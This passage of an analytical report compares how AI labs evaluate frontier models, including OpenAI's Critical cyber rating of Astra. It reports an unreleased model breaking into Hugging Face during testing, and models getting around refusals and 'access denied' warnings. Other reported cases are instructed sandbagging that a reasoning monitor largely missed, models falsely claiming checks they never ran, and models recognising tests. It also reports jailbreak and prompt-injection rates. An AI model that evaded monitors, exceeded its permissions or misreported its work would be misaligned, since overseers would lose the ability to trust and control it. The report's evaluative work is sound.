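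On this account, the rules mostly govern procedure. OpenAI chose its own tiers and decides what residual risk is acceptable, so a company could comply whether its framework is cautious or permissive. The advantage is that a regulator or journalist can compare what a company did with what it promised.

Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, lists version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which dates the comparison to before April 2026, so it may not reflect Anthropic's current rules. The system card for each Claude release cites the version to judge it by. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 for two levels of danger, help with known weapons and help with new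 ones, which are close to OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology.

### The Astra decision

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the rating was for cybersecurity. The definition of Critical matches tier 3 for cyber offence in the table above. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

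Some weeks before the first warning about Astra, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident showed that a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it.

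On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework also required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

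These measures took substantial computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the slowdown can't be attributed entirely to the Critical threshold.

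OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

#### What changed OpenAI's judgement

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used by the Chrome browser, into working attacks. But it may have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) while taking it.

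Expert-led tests most closely matched the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the browser version it had attacked turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

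Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 (38%) of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra also found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

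The difference may arise because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task), while Irregular's test environment had no public internet access. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". There is strong public evidence that Astra can break into *some* hardened systems, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many". OpenAI was still right to call the model Critical, because wrongly treating it as safe would have done far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards.

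#### From Critical to approved

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still get past these refusals. If 20 attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, there would be about an 83% chance of at least one succeeding. The case for release therefore also depends on other safeguards, including filters, account bans and restricted access.

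Restricting access makes a particularly large difference. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first. Attackers now have a strong reason to steal a vetted defender's account, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

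To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while its successor, Astra, never did. But Astra is also better at hiding its intentions. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's.

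Covert underperformance is a problem for the whole process, because an early warning test works only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI concedes that if Astra did try to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI had instructed Astra to do this in these tests, so they are not evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, confidence that Astra falls short of Critical in biology now depends partly on evidence about whether it would deliberately underperform.

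The Safety Advisory Group recommended release based on an internal report, and the leadership agreed. The system card contains a public summary of that report. OpenAI has published no estimate of the remaining risk, so outsiders can examine the safeguards but not how much risk the company accepted. It is also somewhat unclear who does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

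### Harms without a threshold

Mental health and bias have no High or Critical level, and no published rule sets a score on either that would block a release. In practice, developers usually judge a new model against the previous one. The Astra system card gives the share of safe replies in difficult conversations about topics such as self-harm, and reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. Astra also outperformed Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18.

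OpenAI runs the main tests without the product's other safeguards, to make sure the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". But it doesn't publish a passing score, so readers can see that Astra handles these conversations better than its predecessor but can't tell whether it handles them well enough.

Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a test has 500 conversations and a model handles 95% of them safely. A drop of less than about 2.7 percentage points in the next model would not be statistically significant. If five successive models each did 2 points worse than the one before, no single drop would be significant, but the safe rate would have fallen to 85%. Readers can't easily detect such a decline from old system cards, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time and warns against comparing scores from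 different cards.

A lab could solve most of the problem of turning test results into a release decision by testing each model on the same set of conversations and requiring a minimum score. For example, it could commit to delaying a release if clinicians judged more than one in 1,000 replies to simulated users in crisis to be dangerous, or if the rate for any age group rose by more than a set amount. Choosing those limits is a value judgment, but so is accepting the previous model's results as the standard. For bias, the lab could set a maximum difference between groups, such as in how often the model recommends equally qualified men and women for a job.

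### Whether a rival's weaker safeguards should count

Both labs allow themselves to consider what their competitors do. When Google DeepMind assesses misuse risk, it can consider whether a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then probably add little risk. It can also accept a lower level of security if other developers apply the same level to similar models. For its critical levels in machine learning research, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models as a reason to relax safeguards on the model's use, but the security exception still applies.

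OpenAI's version has more conditions. The company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

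The argument for these clauses is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a weapon, a strict filter on an equally capable model may stop few attackers while obstructing many legitimate scientists. Google DeepMind also argues that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

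But the argument assumes that attackers would switch. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and 80 of them would use the unprotected rival anyway. The other 20 would use only the new model, perhaps because they already have an account. If the lab relaxes its safeguards so that 40% of misuse attempts succeed instead of 5%, seven more of those 20 will succeed. The added risk is much smaller than it would be without the rival, but it could still be large for a product with a billion users.

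One of two "similarly capable" models can also give far better help than the other, even though both have passed the same threshold. And a rival can quickly repair its safeguards or withdraw its model, which removes the developer's reason for relaxing its own safeguards. The argument for relaxing them is strongest when the rival has released a model for download, because nobody can recall every copy.

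If one careless company releases a model with weak safeguards, the clauses let every other lab cite that release to justify weakening its own. OpenAI's condition requires a lab's safeguards to stay stronger than the weakest competitor's, but they could be only slightly stronger. Google DeepMind sets no such minimum and doesn't promise to announce when a rival's conduct has influenced a decision.

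The two labs also measure danger against a different baseline from the one they can use to justify accepting it. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, and OpenAI defines its second CBRN tier relative to the tools available in 2021. If a lab then compares its model with competitors' current models to decide whether the risk is acceptable, it can allow the gradual increases in risk that a fixed baseline is meant to catch.

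As a reasonable compromise, a lab could let rivals' models affect its decisions about safeguards that mostly inconvenience legitimate users, but not about the minimum protection against mass-casualty weapons. The lab should name the rival model, publish the evidence that it is equally capable, and review the decision when that model changes. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI based its case for release on its own safeguards and didn't mention weaker safeguards elsewhere.

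## How the labs' frameworks compare in scope and method

System cards are hard to compare because the labs test for different harms, use different methods and describe the results differently. This is a problem for a lab that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's similar model has weaker ones, or for a hospital choosing between chatbots. Some of the differences are only in naming or in where results are published, as when two labs use different names for nearly the same thing or a result missing from a system card is in another document.

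The documents also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, and published a card for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in between. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, and by the end of that month Google had announced a newer model that it calls its strongest (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 dates from July.

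### Which harms each lab tests for

The table shows the kinds of evidence the labs use. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it draws mainly on the September cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, supplemented by the November cards and some earlier trials. "Tested" means that the lab reports an assessment but its summary or outline doesn't specify the kind of evidence. "Not established" means that the documents compared here don't show whether the lab tests for the harm. The table leaves out xAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot, but their absence isn't evidence about what they test.

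| Harm domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Automated tests, some by outsiders | Automated tests; expert red team; human participants (earlier models) | Automated tests; outside testing | Tested |
| Cyber | Automated tests; expert-led tests | Automated tests | Tested | Tested |
| Manipulation | Not established | Simulated influence campaign | Human participants (Gemini 3 Pro) | Not established |
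| Mental health and reliance | Automated tests; simulated users; deployment data | Tested | Not established | Not established |
| Child safety | Automated tests | Tested | Not established | Not established |
| Bias | Not established | Tested | Not established | Not established |
| Privacy | Automated tests of agents that leak data | Conversations about tracking and surveillance | Not established | Not established |
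| Loss of control | Automated tests; replayed internal tasks; outside testing | Tested; monitoring of internal use; outside testing | Tested | Tested |

All four labs assess biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the results that informed the launch covered only these three catastrophic risk domains. The report discusses content safety and the model's general behaviour separately, as matters outside the framework.

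The gaps for Google and Meta therefore don't show that these companies ignore everyday harms. Google DeepMind describes its framework for severe risks as a complement to Google's other safety practices, so one would not expect it to include a bias test.

Filled cells can also mislead, because two labs with entries in the same row may have tested for different harms. In the privacy row, OpenAI tests whether an agent discloses data while it does office work. Without instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra disclosed data in 4.3% of tests, compared with 14.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 instead reports on conversations about tracking and surveillance, in which the model did worse than Opus 5. OpenAI's test is more relevant to a company that wants to protect its customer records, while Anthropic's is more relevant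 to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

The bias row is similarly limited because the results in Anthropic's summary concern politics. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts and scored slightly lower on election integrity, though that difference was within the margin of error. An employer can't tell from these results whether the model would rank a man's job application above a woman's.

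### The same risk under different names

OpenAI calls one of its severe risks "AI self-improvement", Anthropic calls a similar one "automation of AI R&D", and Google DeepMind puts machine learning research in the same domain as misalignment. Despite the different names, all three labs are worried that a model could greatly speed up AI development. They set substantively different thresholds for this risk.

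OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its research staff, and its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development. OpenAI assesses the High level with a set of evaluations, whereas Anthropic's measure depends partly on how quickly its own work progresses, so these results do not show that Astra is the better AI researcher. A lab short of computing power might see little acceleration from a model that would greatly speed up work at a better-equipped lab.

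The labs discuss covert underperformance on tests in different parts of their safety reporting. Google's Argon report covers it in a subsection of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI covers it under monitoring, because it mainly asks whether a monitor would detect the behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August separately from the system cards, covers it in a long argument about misalignment.

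Making that argument is a difference in method. The argument's first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The next claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Other claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one of these judgements were wrong. The card for Opus 5.5 gives the overall conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, but leaves out most of the reasoning and refers to the August report.

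OpenAI's card relies more on specific tests. One measured how often a model tried to get around another model's refusal to permit an action. Sol did so in 5% of trials and Astra never did. In a second test, the obstacle was a warning such as "access denied", and Sol tried to get around it in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on them. OpenAI also reran more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work and found about half as many serious warning flags for Astra as for Sol.

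A test result is easier to check than a claim that something is "very unlikely", but a list of tests may not cover the ways things could go wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with no failures in these tests may still break restrictions elsewhere. Anthropic's structure at least requires the company to state what has to be true for the model to be safe, so the two approaches would work better together.

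Labs also classify similar health evidence differently. OpenAI reports health benchmarks in its system card alongside jailbreaks and hallucinations. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists health under "General Capabilities", together with coding and reasoning, although a wrong answer about a drug overdose is also a safety problem.

### Biological misuse compared

The labs agree most closely on biology. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as High, and Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Both levels concern help with known weapons and differ largely in name. Neither lab placed its model at the next level up (Critical for OpenAI, CB-2 for Anthropic). The labs differ more in how they reach these ratings.

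OpenAI divides its biology tests into three groups, for the High level, for the Critical level and for information only. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that scores fell slightly from the previous model on the High tests and improved a little overall on the Critical ones. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't sure, partly because it may recognise tests and hold back.

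The card also describes some new tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three of them:

- Bio-Probe gives the model the background to a real experiment and a hypothesis, and asks how likely the experiment is to support it. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. It grades the accuracy and novelty of each method separately.
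- A test by Sequitur Research simulates laboratory work. The model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its own results.

Unpublished results are a good choice because the model can't have memorised them, but 21 is a small sample. If each result led to one prediction that was either right or wrong, and the model got 15 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model could be guessing or could be very good. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory, so they presumably inform its rating without deciding it. OpenAI tests creativity because open-ended scientific work could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate.

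None of these three tests measures how well the model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) does, and it shows why "with safeguards" is too vague a description. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested several versions of the same model:

- one with OpenAI's biological classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, switched off
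- one with neither the classifiers nor the model's own training to refuse
- versions with all the safeguards that customers would get

SecureBio gained access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. An early version rarely refused requests from a benchmark about evading screening when the classifiers were off, though every version refused with full safeguards on. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

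If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have found nothing wrong, because the classifiers would have hidden that the model's own refusals, the second line of defence, had almost disappeared. Testing only the version with all safeguards removed would have measured the model's knowledge but not revealed that OpenAI had weakened a safeguard. A biology evaluation should therefore test each layer separately and all of them together.

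This is also one of the few public cases in which a test result clearly changed a model before release. In a related case that Mowshowitz describes from the same card, OpenAI found that its models had become easier to jailbreak and then adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests.

Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in which it had already identified weaknesses that it thought ruled out CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses, which limit how well it could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore kept the rating and applied the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If a model had overcome the weaknesses, Anthropic would presumably have rated it CB-2 and applied stricter rules.

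This is an efficient way to assess a small upgrade, since evaluators know what to look for. It works less well if a new model is dangerous in a way that the old one wasn't. Anthropic also updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report, so earlier and later ratings may not be comparable.

Anthropic's choice of safeguards makes its results harder to summarise as one number. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A biology score for Mythos is a reasonable guide to Fable's underlying biology capability, but it greatly overstates the biology help an ordinary Fable user could get.

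Google starts from scenarios in which a model could help someone cause severe harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, it developed these using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts. Google describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but uses them to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. The Argon report covers threat modelling, separate assessments of the critical and tracked levels, and then additional fixed tests and outside testing.

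Scenarios are closer to a real attack than exam questions are, but two labs could choose different scenarios and reach different conclusions about identical models. To compare the results, a reader would need to know which attackers each lab had in mind and what it assumed they could already do. Labs have a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed list of the most promising attacks would help an attacker.

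Meta judged the remaining risk of Muse Spark acceptable, but its conclusion covers only deployment within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That judgement would not automatically apply if Meta let people download the model, because they could then remove safeguards that Meta controls in its own product. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company updated its framework because protections need to keep pace as its models become more capable and personalised.

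### Manipulation compared

The labs' approaches to manipulation have almost nothing in common. Google DeepMind ran experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people and measured the participants' beliefs and behavior. Anthropic has a model run a covert influence operation in a simulation and scores how effectively it plans and carries out the operation. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks sets a threshold for manipulation.

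Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. It was better at running a campaign than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Because the variant had reduced safety training, the result indicates what someone could do after getting around that training rather than what an ordinary customer could do.

The card for Opus 5.5 also has some evidence on propensity. In multi-turn conversations about influence operations, the ordinary model did worse than Opus 5. The two results are more worrying together than either is alone, because the underlying model is more capable than Opus 5 at running a campaign and the released version handles conversations about campaigns less safely. Anthropic released it anyway, and it reports the campaign test under agentic safety, separately from the evaluations required by its Responsible Scaling Policy. No published score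 on the test would have stopped the release. The next card keeps the category, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

Google's and Anthropic's tests would catch different dangers, so a lab could do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a political consultant wants to run 500 fake accounts before an election, which involves inventing personas, scheduling posts and responding when a platform removes accounts. Anthropic's simulation covers this kind of task but doesn't measure whether anyone changes their vote. Now suppose a bank's chatbot talks a customer into a risky investment. Google's experiments include something very similar, with real people and small amounts of real money, but they wouldn't show whether the model could organise a campaign.

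OpenAI tests for some deceptive behaviour under the heading of alignment. One test checks whether a model misrepresents its work on a coding task, for example by claiming to have run a check it never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did this four times as often as Astra. Another test takes away the model's search tool and records whether it admits it couldn't search. Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. Google DeepMind's researchers count deception as a type of manipulation, so the companies differ partly in how they classify it.

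Tests for deception and tests for persuasion mostly measure different things. A false claim that a program works is usually an attempt to look successful, not to change someone's politics or spending. OpenAI tests for deception because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because deception may indicate that the model puts finishing a task above safety. Neither reason has much to do with persuasion. OpenAI prefers to handle most persuasion risks through monitoring after release, and Meta's three catastrophic domains don't include manipulation.

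The two kinds of result can't be converted into each other. To turn Anthropic's campaign score into an effect on voters, an evaluator would need to know how many people such a campaign reaches and how much each message influences them. To turn Google's result into a campaign score, an evaluator would need to know whether a model that persuades people in a five-message conversation can also coordinate hundreds of accounts. Nobody has published a study that runs both tests on the same models. Such a study would at least show whether the tests rank the models in the same order.

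### Mental health compared

OpenAI publishes the most detail about its mental health tests. The card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, and they react to what the model writes. OpenAI uses long conversations because, it says, some problems appear only over many turns. Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects.

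The choice of metric affects how reassuring a result looks. OpenAI checks every reply in the conversation, not only the last one, and reports the share that comply with its policy. Suppose 98% of replies comply and each conversation contains ten. If failures were independent, a lab that counted conversations free of violations would report only about 82% for the same behaviour (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Failures probably cluster in the hardest conversations, which would bring the two figures closer together, but a reader can't work out how close from the share of compliant replies alone.

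Safeguards vary from test to test within the same card. OpenAI ran its main tests without the product's additional safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group on. For ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. That test is valuable because a user who asks about a medicine in one conversation and writes a goodbye letter in another may not reveal the danger in either.

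OpenAI has also changed its tests quickly. Two weeks after releasing MentalHealthBench, OpenAI included it alongside the simulated conversations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The broader coverage is an improvement, but the company's September and October cards therefore measure somewhat different things.

Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 reports only that the results on mental health and child safety were comparable to those of the company's earlier model, Opus 5. OpenAI also compares Astra with its own earlier model, Sol, and claims that Astra did better. A parent could not use either comparison to judge which company's chatbot would be safer for a depressed teenager.

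Transluce's evaluation can answer the parent's question better, because it ran the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Google's models therefore have public mental health results, published by Transluce, even though a Google safety report may not contain any.

For biology, a reader can see which level a model reached and what safeguards follow from it. There is no threshold for mental health, so a bad result could lead to anything from retraining the model to mentioning the result in a footnote.

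### Why scores from different labs can't be ranked

Even when two labs use the same test, small choices in scoring can reverse the order of the models. OpenAI's results on HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, are a good example because they all come from one company. Longer answers tend to score better on HealthBench because they are more likely to include items on the scoring list. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and correspondingly adds points for shorter answers.

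| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Astra ranks first after the adjustment and third before it. The adjustment is reasonable because a longer answer doesn't necessarily help a frightened patient. But if a rival published an unadjusted score of 58.5, a careless reader could compare it with Astra's adjusted score and conclude that the rival's model was slightly better. The fair comparison would be with Astra's unadjusted 56.9, or between adjusted scores for both models. It also matters which version of the card a reader uses, because OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results for a configuration error 19 days after publishing them.

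OpenAI built many of its hardest tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, partly because the older tests had become too easy. Such tests help the company find out whether it has fixed known faults, but they exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 5% of difficult conversations, and that their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of conversations that the old model failed, it would score 0% and the new one about 95%, even though they are equally safe. OpenAI's tests are less extreme than this, and it warns that older models are expected to score low on its jailbreak test because the prompts were designed to break them. A competitor's model would also have an advantage on such a test, because nobody chose the questions to defeat it.

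The number of attempts can matter even more. The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in websites and files could hijack an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated success rates of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a single attempt would work about 0.6% of the time against Astra and 2.1% against Sol. If a lab published Sol's single-attempt rate beside a rival's 15-attempt rate for Astra, Sol would look about four times as safe, even though attackers given 15 attempts are more than three times as likely to hijack it.

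Safeguards can also change how models rank. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna caused unintended harm slightly more often than Sol when neither had instructions about when to ask for confirmation (19.7% against 18.8%). With those instructions, which customers get by default, Luna caused harm slightly less often than Sol (7.2% against 8.0%). Both differences may be due to chance. Astra was clearly the safest with or without the instructions, but Sol's harm rate went from more than five times Astra's without them to less than three times with them.

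Labs also have to decide how long a model may reason before it answers. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests such as those on mental health at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use its models. It highlighted results at the highest setting for Astra's alignment tests. Both choices are sensible, since a person in distress probably uses the default chatbot, while an agent with a difficult task may reason for hours. But a rival that tested mental health at its highest setting could score better than OpenAI even if its product were no safer.

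A model's ability to recognise a test makes all these comparisons less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If one lab's model behaves well only when it suspects a test, and another's behaves the same all the time, the first could score higher yet be more dangerous in use. Adding more test questions won't correct this error, because the model can recognise those too.

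The labs could make some scores comparable without agreeing on a complete framework if each ran the same open benchmark, such as MentalHealthBench, on its standard consumer product and on the model without additional safeguards. They would have to use the same version, grader and length adjustment, and publish the number of attempts and the reasoning setting. OpenAI wrote MentalHealthBench, so its models may have an advantage on it. A benchmark from an organisation that does not sell models would be better.

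## Checking the labs' evaluations from outside

Readers of a system card can't rerun most of its tests, because the lab keeps private many of the prompts, the unreleased versions of the model and the users' conversations. Outside researchers have made the labs' work somewhat easier to judge by tallying which harms developers report on and scoring their safety frameworks. In 2026, a few of these researchers also began working inside the labs.

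### How many evaluations involve people

When Weidinger and colleagues proposed their three layers in 2023, they also surveyed existing evaluations of generative AI. They placed 85.6% at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a peer-reviewed 2024 review by Rauh and colleagues, covered more than 200 evaluations and again found that most examined the model without its context of use. Few dealt with anything other than text, and some known risks had no evaluations.

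These figures are out of date, since they predate OpenAI's month-long trial with ChatGPT users and Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments. They also give a short benchmark the same weight as an experiment with thousands of participants, so the shares could stay the same even if the evidence about people improved a great deal.

### What developers report about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at what developers publish about their own models. They read 186 reports that developers had released with a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They used the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed for evaluating a system itself, from bias to the labour of content moderators, and graded the detail of the reporting in each:

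- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
- 2: concrete results, but little about the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context

Developers' own reports received an average grade of 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Third-party evaluations scored higher in all seven categories. Their odds of receiving a higher grade were roughly 9 to 106 times those of developers' reports, depending on the category.

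Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party studies category by category, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a release report got a 0 for every category it left out. A developer that published one excellent evaluation of bias and nothing else would average 0.43 (3/7), while an academic paper with the same evaluation could get a 3. The comparison is good evidence that a reader who wants details about bias should look beyond the system card, but weaker evidence that outsiders do more careful work.

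The table gives the average grades for the release reports of four large developers.

| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Disparate performance | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
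| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

The low grades near the bottom matter most because outsiders can't make up for them. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how many people it hired to label data, in which countries and on what terms. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned this labour. Energy use can be hard for even the developer to assess. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't reveal their data centre's zip code, which makes it harder to work out the environmental impact.

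Reporting on environmental costs has clearly declined, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The trend for bias is less clear. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the data. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so the rise may not last, but it makes a general decline harder to claim. Comparisons between models from the same company are more convincing because they don't depend on which companies released models in a given period. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

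Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. A third said companies concentrate on toxic content because they see it as a greater risk to their reputation than bias or unequal performance. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they are a reason not to assume that a lab left out a harm because it found no problem.

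Reuel and colleagues graded developers on how much they disclosed and did not judge the quality of their tests. A lab that fully documented a stereotype test built on pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon" could get a 3. The researchers also left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how others deploy the model. A developer could therefore get top marks in every category even if no one had studied its users. The researchers collected their sources between July and October 2025, so the grades don't cover system cards published in 2026.

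### What a score for a safety framework measures

For severe risks, outsiders can examine what the labs have promised to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas. They scored each criterion from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100%, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

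| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
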